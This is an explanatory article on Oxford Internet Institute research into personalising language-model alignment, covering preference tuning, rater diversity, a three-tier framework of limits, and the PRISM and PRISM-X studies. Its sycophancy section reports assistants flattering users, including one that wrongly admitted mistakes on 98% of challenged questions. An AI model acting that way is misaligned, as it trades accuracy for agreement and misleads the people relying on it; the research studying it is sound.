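# Oxford Internet Institute research on personalised alignment of language models, 2023 to 2025

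## Whose preferences language models learned before 2023

Personalised alignment means adapting a language model's outputs to an individual user, so two people who type the same prompt can get different answers. Since early 2023, a group of researchers, mostly at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), a department of the University of Oxford, has studied whose preferences language models learn in training and how far a model should adapt to each user.

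Hannah Rose Kirk leads the work. She began a doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII) in September 2021, according to its *Hannah Rose Kirk* page. A later OII biography also lists a post at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. She wrote the group's first paper on the subject, in March 2023, with Bertie Vidgen, Paul Röttger and Scott Hale, all then at the OII. By that autumn Röttger had moved to Bocconi University in Milan. Vidgen and Hale also listed the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, as an affiliation, and Hale listed Meedan, a technology non-profit.

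The March 2023 paper opens with a criticism of how developers were training their models. Readers need some knowledge of that training to understand the criticism.

### From text prediction to preference tuning

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Alignment is the work of closing that gap so that the model behaves as people want. A popular shorthand for this goal, from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), is that the model should be helpful, honest and harmless, though the paper describes these as "subtle and ambiguous criteria".

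The usual method is preference tuning, which means training a model on people's judgements of which of its answers are better. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its language model at the time, to imitate these answers (supervised fine-tuning). For each prompt in a second set of about 33,000, the contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers. OpenAI used those rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that gives an answer to a prompt a single numerical score. Finally, it trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

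*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, includes an example of a comparison between two answers. The prompt is a request for help understanding how a US presidential election works. In one answer, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a Google search. In the other, it explains the Electoral College fluently but gives the total number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win, instead of 538. A rater who sees such a pair picks one answer, and in the plain version of the method the reward model receives only that choice, not the rater's reasons or background.

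The reward model turns choices into scores through a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a rater picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Suppose the fluent answer scores 3 and the honest one 1. The formula then predicts that raters will pick the fluent one about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until such predictions fit the choices raters actually made. Anthropic's researchers had marked the honest answer as the better of the two, and their reward models strongly preferred the other. (People wrote this pair, whereas the reward models had trained only on machine-written answers, which may explain the error.)

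In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score if the language model drifts too far from the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. InstructGPT's raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

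Two months after the Oxford paper, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shorter route, usually abbreviated to DPO. Write $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that the model under training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{ref}$ for the same probability in the starting model, and $\beta$ for the strength of the drift penalty. The model that best trades reward against drift has a known form, and solving it for the reward gives

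$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. A developer can therefore replace the scores with the language model's own probabilities and train directly on the raters' choices. In the election example, a vote for the honest answer makes the model more likely to write that answer, and less likely to write the fluent one, than it was at the start. DPO needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. But it still needs the comparisons, so it leaves open the question of who makes them, which concerned the Oxford group.

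### The Oxford diagnosis

In March 2023, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues argued in *Personalisation within bounds* that work on alignment was unclear about what the word means, what developers are aligning models to, and whose judgement counts.

They distinguished two meanings of alignment. One was functional alignment, where a model follows instructions and does not exploit a badly specified objective, and the other was the attempt to instil "shared" human values. A model could do well on the first and still express views that half its users find objectionable. To describe what a model could be aligned to, they drew on the distinction between instructions, intentions, preferences and values set out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). These can conflict even for a single user. For example, someone's request for a crash diet may conflict with the value they place on their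 health.

Later that year, in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, the same four authors (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compared "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term that people can all support because nobody has defined it precisely. Collecting data requires somebody to tell raters what to look for, so the authors proposed that dataset builders declare two choices. The first is whether raters judge answers in general ("which is better?") or on named traits such as honesty. The second is whether the builder defines those terms in detail ("prescriptive") or leaves raters to interpret them ("descriptive").

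The March paper criticised providers for too often writing prescriptive guidelines for subjective matters. The guidelines for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and cited its sources, were clearly prescriptive. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave contractors a video, a long instruction document and a ranked list of criteria, with unsupported claims at the top, to make comparisons "as unambiguous as possible". Prescription seems hard to object to when contractors are judging whether a reference supports a claim, which is mostly not a matter of taste. The Oxford criticism applies more strongly to their last rating, for overall usefulness.

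Not every provider gave its raters detailed guidelines. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic told their raters that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise let them interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit". Anthropic's researchers and raters agreed on about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%, while the WebGPT researchers and their contractors agreed on 74%. The tasks differed, so the gap is only suggestive, but one would expect looser guidelines to reduce agreement because they leave more to each rater's judgement and less to the provider's.

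Kirk and colleagues used the phrase "tyranny of the crowdworker" to describe how data collection relied on a small number of paid raters, typically fewer than 100 and mostly in the United States. In WebGPT, the top five of 56 contractors supplied about half the data. In Anthropic's 2022 project, roughly 20 workers supplied about 80%. Bai and colleagues, who reported the Anthropic figure, gave it while explaining how they chose which workers to keep, and they later hired more people on another platform, so it may describe an early stage of collection and not the finished dataset. Both figures are now dated and don't show how developers collect feedback today.

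Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had already acknowledged much of this in a section titled "Who are we aligning to?". They wrote that their models learned the preferences of mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia, the researchers who wrote those contractors' instructions, and customers from a waitlist that had begun with OpenAI's own employees. They also suggested training models that different groups could condition on their own preferences, which is close to the Oxford idea of personalised alignment.

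OpenAI also reported that a second set of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. Reward models trained on some of the contractors predicted the choices of the others with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the contractors they had trained on. So the preferences were not just quirks of the 40 people who supplied them. But the second set came from the same two vendors, and the test cannot show whether people who would never sign up for such work share those preferences.

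### What the wider literature showed

Two projects could be outliers, but Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed the wider field. Their review, *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, had been announced in a footnote to the March paper and appeared that December at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. The reviewers searched two large archives by keyword for papers up to February 2023 and followed up references, which gave them 95 papers. Fifty of these used human feedback to steer large language models.

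Almost all of the 50 papers relied on crowdworkers, and most employed fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate a model. In at least 13, the authors did some of the work themselves, such as writing seed examples, drafting the principles a model should follow or judging its outputs. Only nine documented their raters well, for example with a demographic breakdown. Kirk and colleagues describe the typical rater as American, English-speaking and aged between 25 and 34, but this description can rest only on the papers that reported demographics.

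The review also gives reasons to doubt that recruiting more raters would be enough. It lists five unsolved problems, and a small, unrepresentative workforce is only the last. People disagree about values, and researchers use "preference" and "value" to mean different things. Feedback covers a tiny part of what users might ask, so a model that has learned to rebut Holocaust denial will not necessarily respond well to someone who denies that vaccines work. Turning "good" into a rating scale creates further disagreement, even when the guidelines are long. A broader pool of raters would reveal these disagreements but not settle them. The group attempted to build such a pool with PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, which it released the following year (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Project*).

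### Implicit personalisation

If a few dozen people supply the judgements used to train a model, and a company's guidelines shape how they judge, the model is already tailored to particular people's preferences. Kirk and colleagues call this unplanned tailoring to raters and designers implicit personalisation, and describe the process as "haphazard and chaotic". The label is a little odd, because the model does not adapt to its users. They all get the same model, with preferences that came from its raters and designers. But the label challenges the assumption that an unpersonalised model is neutral, which makes explicit personalisation, in which a model learns from each user's own feedback, seem less of a departure. Kirk and colleagues wanted explicit personalisation to happen only within limits set by states and providers.

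There was less evidence that this tailoring affected what models wrote than there was about who the raters were. Kirk and colleagues cite a study by Ethan Perez and others in which more RLHF training gave a model more polarised views on gun rights and immigration, and a liberal slant. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared models' answers with American opinion polls on 1,498 questions. It found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model tuned on human feedback, expressed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden, which is more uniform than any real group of Americans. Both results suggest that tuning narrows the range of opinion in a model, but neither isolates the cause. The effect could come from the raters' own politics, from the guidelines, or from the optimisation itself, which rewards whichever answer wins most often.

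### Raters and sycophancy

Raters might also pass on a liking for being agreed with, which has little to do with nationality or politics. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five commercial assistants they tested. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. To look for a cause, they had GPT-4 label 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, the one with the 20 prolific workers, on 23 features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also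 rewarded truthfulness.

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 complicate the conclusion many researchers once drew from this, that preference tuning makes models sycophantic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often raters chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on answers. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited raters from five countries to study differences in values. When the user had made an unsound moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly against it. The datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions, so the contrast does not prove that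 a broader pool of raters removes the bias towards agreeable answers. It does support the Oxford group's premise that the choice of raters, and of what to ask them, affects the data.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Larger commercial models may behave differently. If the result holds for them too, much of the responsibility lies with the developers who choose the example answers a model first imitates, rather than with the raters. A more representative panel of raters would then come too late in training to undo that choice.

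## The proposal to personalise within limits, 2023 to 2024

A broader panel of raters would still produce one model for everybody. In March 2023, Kirk and colleagues instead proposed explicit personalisation within limits. At the time, no widely used chatbot learned from each user's feedback, and the authors admitted that much of their paper was "informed speculation". In *Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Kirk, Hale and Vidgen (2024) announced a revised version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2024. By then, ChatGPT could remember a user's preferences and personal details between conversations.

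### Adding the user to the formula

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability based on the words before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of those probabilities:

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Here $w_{<t}$ stands for all the words before word $t$. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, defined personalised alignment by making each probability depend on the user, $U_i$, as well:

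$$p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, U_i)$$

Suppose two people ask for help planning a wedding, and the model has written "First, book the". Without $U_i$, "church" is equally likely to come next for both people, but with it, "church" can be likely for the one who mentioned a Catholic ceremony last week and unlikely for the one who mentioned a registry office.

The formula doesn't specify how the model learns about the user. A developer can put a description of the user in front of every prompt, let the model search the user's files, or tune it further on the user's ratings. Of these methods, only tuning changes the model itself. A description or a retrieved file reaches the model as extra words in the prompt, so in those cases $U_i$ is part of $w_{<t}$.

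How much the user takes part also matters. Active methods learn from what users deliberately state or rate, while passive methods infer preferences from demographics, chat history or behaviour. Kirk and colleagues expected passive methods to lead to more profiling and loss of privacy, and active ratings to reinforce users' existing biases more. They did not claim that personalised models give people what they would want on reflection, especially not models that rely on passive inference.

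The authors called personalised alignment "adaptive not selective". Someone who picks a model from a marketplace gets one that somebody else adapted for a group, and it doesn't learn about the person who picked it. They compared this to buying a suit off the peg instead of having one made. They thought a model for a small community would have many of the same benefits and risks as a personalised one, so the distinction matters more for defining personalised alignment than for policy.

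A model can adapt its style, its knowledge or its values. If a user is planning a wedding, style determines whether the plan is a terse checklist or a chatty letter. Knowledge includes the budget, or the fact that the bride's father uses a wheelchair. Values affect what the model treats as a typical wedding. When WebGPT's developers asked it what a wedding looks like, its answer prioritised Western and American customs, and the Oxford group argued that a personalised model could start from the user's own culture. The group was willing to give users complete freedom over style, which poses little risk to anyone else, but it is harder to decide how much freedom they should have over values.

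### Benefits and the risks that come with them

Both versions of the paper contain a taxonomy of benefits and risks for individuals and society. The authors compiled it from two earlier lists of harms, one for language models and one for algorithmic systems, and from research on human feedback, recommender systems and social media. In 2023 they also planned to interview users, companies and policymakers, but the 2024 taxonomy again draws on existing literature. They set benefits beside corresponding risks but did not rank them by likelihood or severity, so the taxonomy can help a developer notice risks but not decide which to address first.

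Personalisation that makes a model more useful also makes people more dependent on it. A tutor that tracks what a student knows can teach better, which gives the student more reason to rely on it, including when it is wrong. A company that earns money from the time people spend on its product has little reason to discourage this reliance.

Companionship is just as hard to separate from anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human traits to things that aren't human. The warmth that makes a chatbot comforting also encourages people to become attached and share secrets. Kirk and colleagues cited reports of users falling in love with chatbots on Replika and Character.AI, two companion services. In a 2023 footnote, they did weigh the benefits against the risks, and judged that the risks of using such models for mental health care or emotional support were greater. The group later ran trials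 that measured attachment.

Autonomy and profiling are easier to separate. Users gain control when they set their own preferences. Profiling begins when a system knows too little about someone and guesses based on similar people. For example, it might plan a Hindu wedding for an atheist because they have an Indian surname. The authors criticised one system for inferring that a parent who spoke of "forcing my daughter to sleep in her own bed" valued power and conformity. A developer can forbid such guesses without reducing users' control. DeepMind had already given its Sparrow chatbot a rule against making assumptions about users.

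At the level of society, the authors identified representation as a benefit and polarisation as a risk. A model that can adopt each user's worldview no longer imposes its makers' worldview on everyone, but it may stop showing people any view except their own.

### The three tiers

The 2023 framework divides decisions among the model provider, which supplies the underlying model; the application provider, which builds a product on it; and the end user. One company can fill both provider roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

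Tier one contains immutable restrictions on output that is very likely to be illegal under national or supranational law. The paper's examples are terrorist content, written child sexual abuse material, and threats of physical violence or sexual assault. The list varies by jurisdiction, and the model provider must enforce it.

Tier two contains whatever else a model or application provider decides to forbid or require, according to its own values. A provider might impose a house style, or require the model to present several views on whether to legalise cannabis.

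At tier three, users decide what kind of answers they want, but their settings cannot override tier one or the application provider's rules. The provider cannot override tier one either.

Suppose a best man uses a chatbot to prepare for a wedding. Under tier three, he can get the seating plan as a table, have the model remember his budget, and ask it to follow Hindu custom. If he asks for a speech full of "anti-woke" jokes, the answer depends on whose model he is using. In 2024, the authors gave such jokes as an example of something that one developer might allow and another forbid. If tier two rules them out, the model could respond with a warning, an explanation or an offer of support. If he asks for a message threatening to beat up the bride's former boyfriend, tier one applies and the model should refuse, regardless of what he or the application provider has chosen.

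A model provider's limits apply to every application built on its model. The authors compared this to the power of app stores and hosting companies over online platforms, and called it "both an opportunity and a threat".

### What changed in 2024

The 2024 taxonomy kept the overall structure of the 2023 version but listed respect for a user's values as a separate benefit, instead of including it under a general heading on utility. In 2023 the authors expected personalised models to affect mostly minimum-wage and routine work, but in 2024 they thought higher-income office jobs might be more exposed.

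They revised their account of the limits more heavily. Tier one became "formal regulatory bounds" and tier two "discretionary organisational bounds". Users are free to personalise within what the model can do, the law permits and the provider allows. They also sketched how political philosophers might justify the limits. Mill's harm principle, for example, would permit any personalisation that doesn't hurt others. They left the full argument to later work.

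The treatment of politics also changed. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues suggested that models might express different political views "only within the limits of liberal democratic values", which excluded fascism. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues still warned about racist and extremist models, but wrote that one developer could let users align a model with far-right or far-left values while another allowed only centrist positions. The 2024 account is more realistic about who decides, but it gives less protection because it leaves each company to decide how to handle extremism that breaks no law.

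### Objections and the authors' replies

The authors rely on existing law to make tier one legitimate, so it is only as legitimate as that law. In a country that bans "promoting" same-sex relationships, a model might have to refuse when two men ask for help with their wedding. The 2024 version mentions supranational rights frameworks alongside national law, which could help answer this objection, but the authors don't say which should prevail when the two conflict. In 2023 they conceded that they had not fully worked out which rules belong in which tier, and that anyone with enough skill and computing power could run an open model, such as Meta's LLaMA, without observing the tiers.

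Personalising values might also create echo chambers. The authors took this risk seriously, but their evidence came from older technologies and they overstated some of it. They cited Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow as finding that ideologically segregated networks were an important driver of voting preferences in the 2016 US election. The study instead reported that people in such networks were more likely to believe news stories favouring their own candidate. On the risk itself, the authors pointed out that a user can want answers rooted in their own culture and still want to hear other views. They also suggested designing models to preserve debate and excluding extremist views from personalisation. But a rule that models must present several viewpoints belongs to tier two, so a provider can leave it out if it thinks its users would rather hear agreement.

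Then there is the work of giving feedback, which moves from paid raters to unpaid users. The authors raised this themselves, calling it "a form of extractive volunteer labour", and noted that it would fall most heavily on minorities whom the default model serves badly. Their reply in 2024 was that passive signals, such as a user leaving a chat, take less effort than ratings. By their own account, though, passive methods make profiling more likely, so users who are spared the work may pay for it in privacy. (The group later asked PRISM's participants what they thought of the two approaches.)

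### Combining people's views instead

Other researchers would rather keep a shared model and find a fairer way to combine people's views. The best argument for this is that many of a model's answers affect people other than the user. For example, what the chatbot writes can affect the bride's former boyfriend, but personalisation gives him no say in it.

Ordinary preference tuning already combines raters' views, but crudely, because it favours whichever answer most of them prefer. Majority preferences can also be inconsistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent this cycle, and the best fit under the Bradley–Terry formula is a three-way tie. Vincent Conitzer and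 colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should choose their method of combining feedback deliberately, drawing on social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

Michiel Bakker and colleagues had built one such system in 2022, a model that writes consensus statements for people who disagree on moral and political questions. As Kirk and colleagues describe it, a reward model first predicts each person's preferences, and a social welfare function then combines those predictions into one score for the group. The choice of function can change which statement scores highest. If three people would rate one statement 7, 7 and 1 and another 4, 4 and 4, the first scores higher when the function averages the ratings, while the second scores higher when the function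 uses only the least satisfied person's rating.

AI companies have also consulted the public on general rules. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a "constitution", a written list of rules for training a model, and trained a model on the result. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding such rules democratically. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with its existing rules, and made some changes where they didn't.

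Combining views still requires a decision about whose views to include. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed 281 papers, 75 of which treated alignment as aggregating and optimising preferences. They found that researchers across the literature often failed to define the population a model was meant to serve.

The two approaches suit different decisions. Two couples who want different weddings don't need a compromise, but a rule about threats has to be the same for everyone. Tiers one and two consist of shared rules, so personalisation within limits depends on a collective way of setting those limits, which the Oxford papers don't supply. The methods also overlap, because Bakker's system has to model each person's preferences before combining them. The Oxford group cited that system as evidence that personalisation was technically feasible.

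### OpenAI's rules on customisation

OpenAI had proposed personalisation within limits a month before the Oxford group's first paper. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), it promised a ChatGPT that each user could customise "up to limits defined by society", even if OpenAI strongly disagreed with the results. The company warned that extreme customisation could produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". It wanted public input on both the defaults and the hard limits, to avoid concentrating power in its own hands. The Oxford group added a fuller account of the risks and a division of responsibility.

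OpenAI now writes the limits into its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document about how its models should behave. The document ranks instructions by authority, and the ranking resembles the Oxford tiers except at the top.

| Who decides | Oxford tiers | OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| State | Tier one, through law | No separate level, though OpenAI's root rules cover breaking the law |
| Model provider | Enforces tier one and can add tier two rules | Root and system rules |
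| Application provider | Tier two | Developer instructions |
| User | Tier three | User instructions |

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change. In March 2026 OpenAI had explained that if it trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI still adjudicates morality on a narrower scale, because only it can write root rules.

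OpenAI also treats personalising style differently from personalising values. Under the 2025 rules, a user's history could override the weakest defaults, called guidelines, but overriding anything stronger required an explicit instruction. Under the 2026 rules, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), style should adapt to what people prefer. Users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. In the Oxford group's terms, passive personalisation is acceptable for style, while a change of perspective requires an active request. The group had drawn both distinctions but had not combined them into a rule.

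OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the 2026 revision, calls for models that understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. This requires models to infer more about users, so the new text, which Mowshowitz quotes, lets a model point out that someone may regret sending an angry email but forbids it to treat its prediction of a user's decision as the decision itself. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

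## The PRISM dataset of 2024 and the return to its participants in 2025

The 2023 proposal relied on speculation about what users would want from a personalised model. To collect evidence, the Oxford group asked 1,500 people in late 2023 how they wanted AI to behave and had them rate real AI answers. In September 2025 it invited them back to judge models trained on those ratings.

### How PRISM collected feedback

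For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit participants born in 75 countries. In the UK and the US they recruited samples of about 300 people that roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies with quotas, so that countries with many Prolific workers would not make up too much of the dataset.

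Participants first filled in a survey in which they described their values and wrote instructions for an AI model in their own words, including any behaviour they didn't want to see. They also used sliders to rate how much they cared about particular traits. Most wanted models to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. The group hoped to represent participants' values, but participants were split on whether a model should reflect their own values or culture. The average score for that was 54, with answers spread widely on both sides.

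Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 went on to talk to the models. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models, picked at random from a set of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers to each further message. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers, with each score linked to a profile of the person who gave it.

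The PRISM dataset records both stated preferences, which are what people say they want from AI in a survey, and contextual preferences, which are how they rate actual answers in a conversation. After each conversation, participants also scored how much traits such as factuality had influenced their choice of model. These scores correlated only weakly with what the same people had said in the survey, which may be partly due to the design of the task. Still, a model personalised from written instructions could differ from one personalised from ratings.

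NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave the PRISM paper its 2024 best-paper award for datasets and benchmarks. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Awards*, Cuturi, Belgrave and colleagues (2024) wrote that it "enables research on pluralism and disagreements in RLHF".

### Topics and model rankings

In the first of the paper's three case studies, Kirk and colleagues examined whether different people raise different topics. Software sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics, and the researchers tested whether members of particular groups were more likely to raise each one. About 11% of these tests found a significant difference, compared with about 1% expected by chance at the threshold used. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more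 than people from any other region.

These differences were modest compared with the overlap. Of the small clusters of similar messages, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would be. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked whether God exists. People who asked the same question and got the same answer still rated it differently, so differences in topic cannot account for all the disagreement.

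The second case study ranked the models, using a method related to Google's PageRank. Models rank by how much time someone would spend at each in the long run if they kept moving between models, tending to move to whichever beats the current one most often. The order depended on the subject. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ranked high in conversations about controversial topics but not in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. The order also depended on the raters. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only Americans' ratings counted, Meta's Llama 7B fell seven places among raters in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among raters in Africa.

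The regional results deserve some caution. When Kirk and colleagues repeated the ranking with random samples of 100 people, the top ten models were nearly tied. PRISM has only 118 participants born in Africa and 60 born in Asia, so the shifts for those groups could easily be noise.

GPT models also did much worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena. In MLCommons' *Introducing PRISM*, Rafael Mosquera, an engineer and co-author, calls it "very surprising" that participants rated GPT-4 below Zephyr-7B on average. Style explains part of the difference. A refusal lowered an answer's score by about nine points and a stock phrase such as "As an AI" lowered it by about two, while a numbered or bulleted list raised it by seven. But all the features the researchers measured explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Chatbot Arena's users also ask for more help with coding and other tasks, which may suit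 GPT-4 better than arguments about religion.

### Choosing a model for other people

In the third case study, the researchers examined how the choice of raters affects everyone else. They drew groups of raters at random, found the existing model that each group rated highest, and checked how the wider population had rated that model. This was a substitute for the ideal method, training a separate model on each group's feedback.

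Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. Groups of 100 American men tended to pick models that served women and non-binary people worse than the models picked by representative groups did. Groups of 100 white Americans picked models that the US sample as a whole rated slightly better than those picked by representative groups, but non-white participants were worse off, which the average rating alone would not show.

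In the same analysis, the most popular model in the US sample had a 45% chance of winning against three randomly chosen rivals, compared with 25% by luck alone. Its chance against all 20 rivals at once could only be lower, so no model was the first choice of a majority. Kirk and colleagues concluded that we should not expect a single model to satisfy everyone.

That conclusion is plausible, but the 45% figure is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Someone can be quite satisfied with the answer they rate second. And if everyone had the same tastes but the quality of each model's answers varied from prompt to prompt, the best model would still often lose to one of three rivals. To find out whether individual taste matters, researchers need to compare a model that adapts to each person with one that doesn't.

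### Limits of the data

PRISM has a broader pool of raters than earlier datasets, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it still relies too heavily on crowdworkers. All the participants came from one platform, about 65% were white, and 99% of the text is in English. The models date from 2023, and their developers had already tuned them, so participants could only choose among answers that the tuning had made likely. The researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length would not affect the ratings, but the answers averaged 89 words. Ratings of such short answers may not apply to longer ones.

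Participants chose their own topics and saw different models, which makes it hard to separate a preference for what an answer said from a preference for how it was written. Some may also have picked a badly behaved model because it was more fun to talk to. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025), a reanalysis of the data, partly supports this concern. Overall, people favoured well-reasoned, nuanced answers and rated toxic ones lower. But in conversations about controversial topics, a more toxic answer was more likely to get the top score, other things being equal. People who wrote toxic messages also rated toxic answers higher, so a model that learned from their feedback could become more toxic with them.

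### Personalised reward models

Because PRISM records who gave each score, other researchers have used it to build reward models that differ between people. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write person $i$'s reward as a weighted sum of a few scoring functions that everyone shares:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_i^j \, \phi^j(x,y)$$

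Here $\phi^j(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ under function $j$, and $\lambda_i^j$ is the weight person $i$ gives that score. Once the functions exist, a new user only needs to make about 10 well-chosen comparisons to supply the weights. On PRISM, the method outperformed the alternatives it was tested against. In a separate test, real users preferred its answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time.

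*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) later used a similar formula, but split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. The results were less encouraging. The personal part did not reliably improve predictions of which answers people would choose on PRISM, or on Community Alignment, where each person had supplied far more comparisons. When the researchers planted artificial preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can detect strong individual preferences. It may miss weaker ones because PRISM has so little data per person.

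Both papers test how well a formula predicts choices or how a method compares with a default model. Neither reports asking PRISM's participants whether they prefer a model trained on their own ratings to one trained on everybody's.

### PRISM-X

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a new experiment in September 2025 with 530 of the original participants, born in 52 countries, and published the results as *PRISM-X* in May 2026. The share of participants who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32% since 2023, but 92% agreed that the instructions they had written in 2023 still reflected their preferences.

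Each person compared four models without knowing which was which. The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already preference-tuned. The pooled model was the same Llama, tuned further on everyone's PRISM feedback with ordinary DPO, which trains directly on raters' choices. The personalised model was trained on the same feedback but also learned who had given it. The prompted model was Llama without the PRISM tuning, with text about the user placed before every prompt. For some participants this text gave only demographics, and for others it added a summary of their preferences written by GPT-4o.

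The personalised model used personalised DPO, which adds a learned vector for each user. A language model converts every word or piece of a word into a list of numbers before processing it. Personalised DPO puts extra numbers in front of the prompt, taking up the space of ten word pieces but corresponding to no actual words. For user $i$, these numbers are a weighted mix of $K$ components that all users share:

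$$e_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik} V_k$$

Training adjusts the components $V_k$, the user's weights $w_{ik}$ and the language model together. If the user preferred answer $y_1$ to $y_2$, it increases the margin

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1|x,e_i)}{\pi_{ref}(y_1|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2|x,e_i)}{\pi_{ref}(y_2|x)}$$

This is the usual DPO margin with the user's vector added. The model also trains on each comparison with a generic vector in place of $e_i$, so it learns common preferences and has a vector to use for new users. Two people who ask whether God exists can get different answers from the same model, because different vectors precede the question.

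Participants wrote an opening message in each of PRISM's three conversation types and in a new one about emotional wellbeing. They saw four models' answers side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and gave the most they would hypothetically pay for each.

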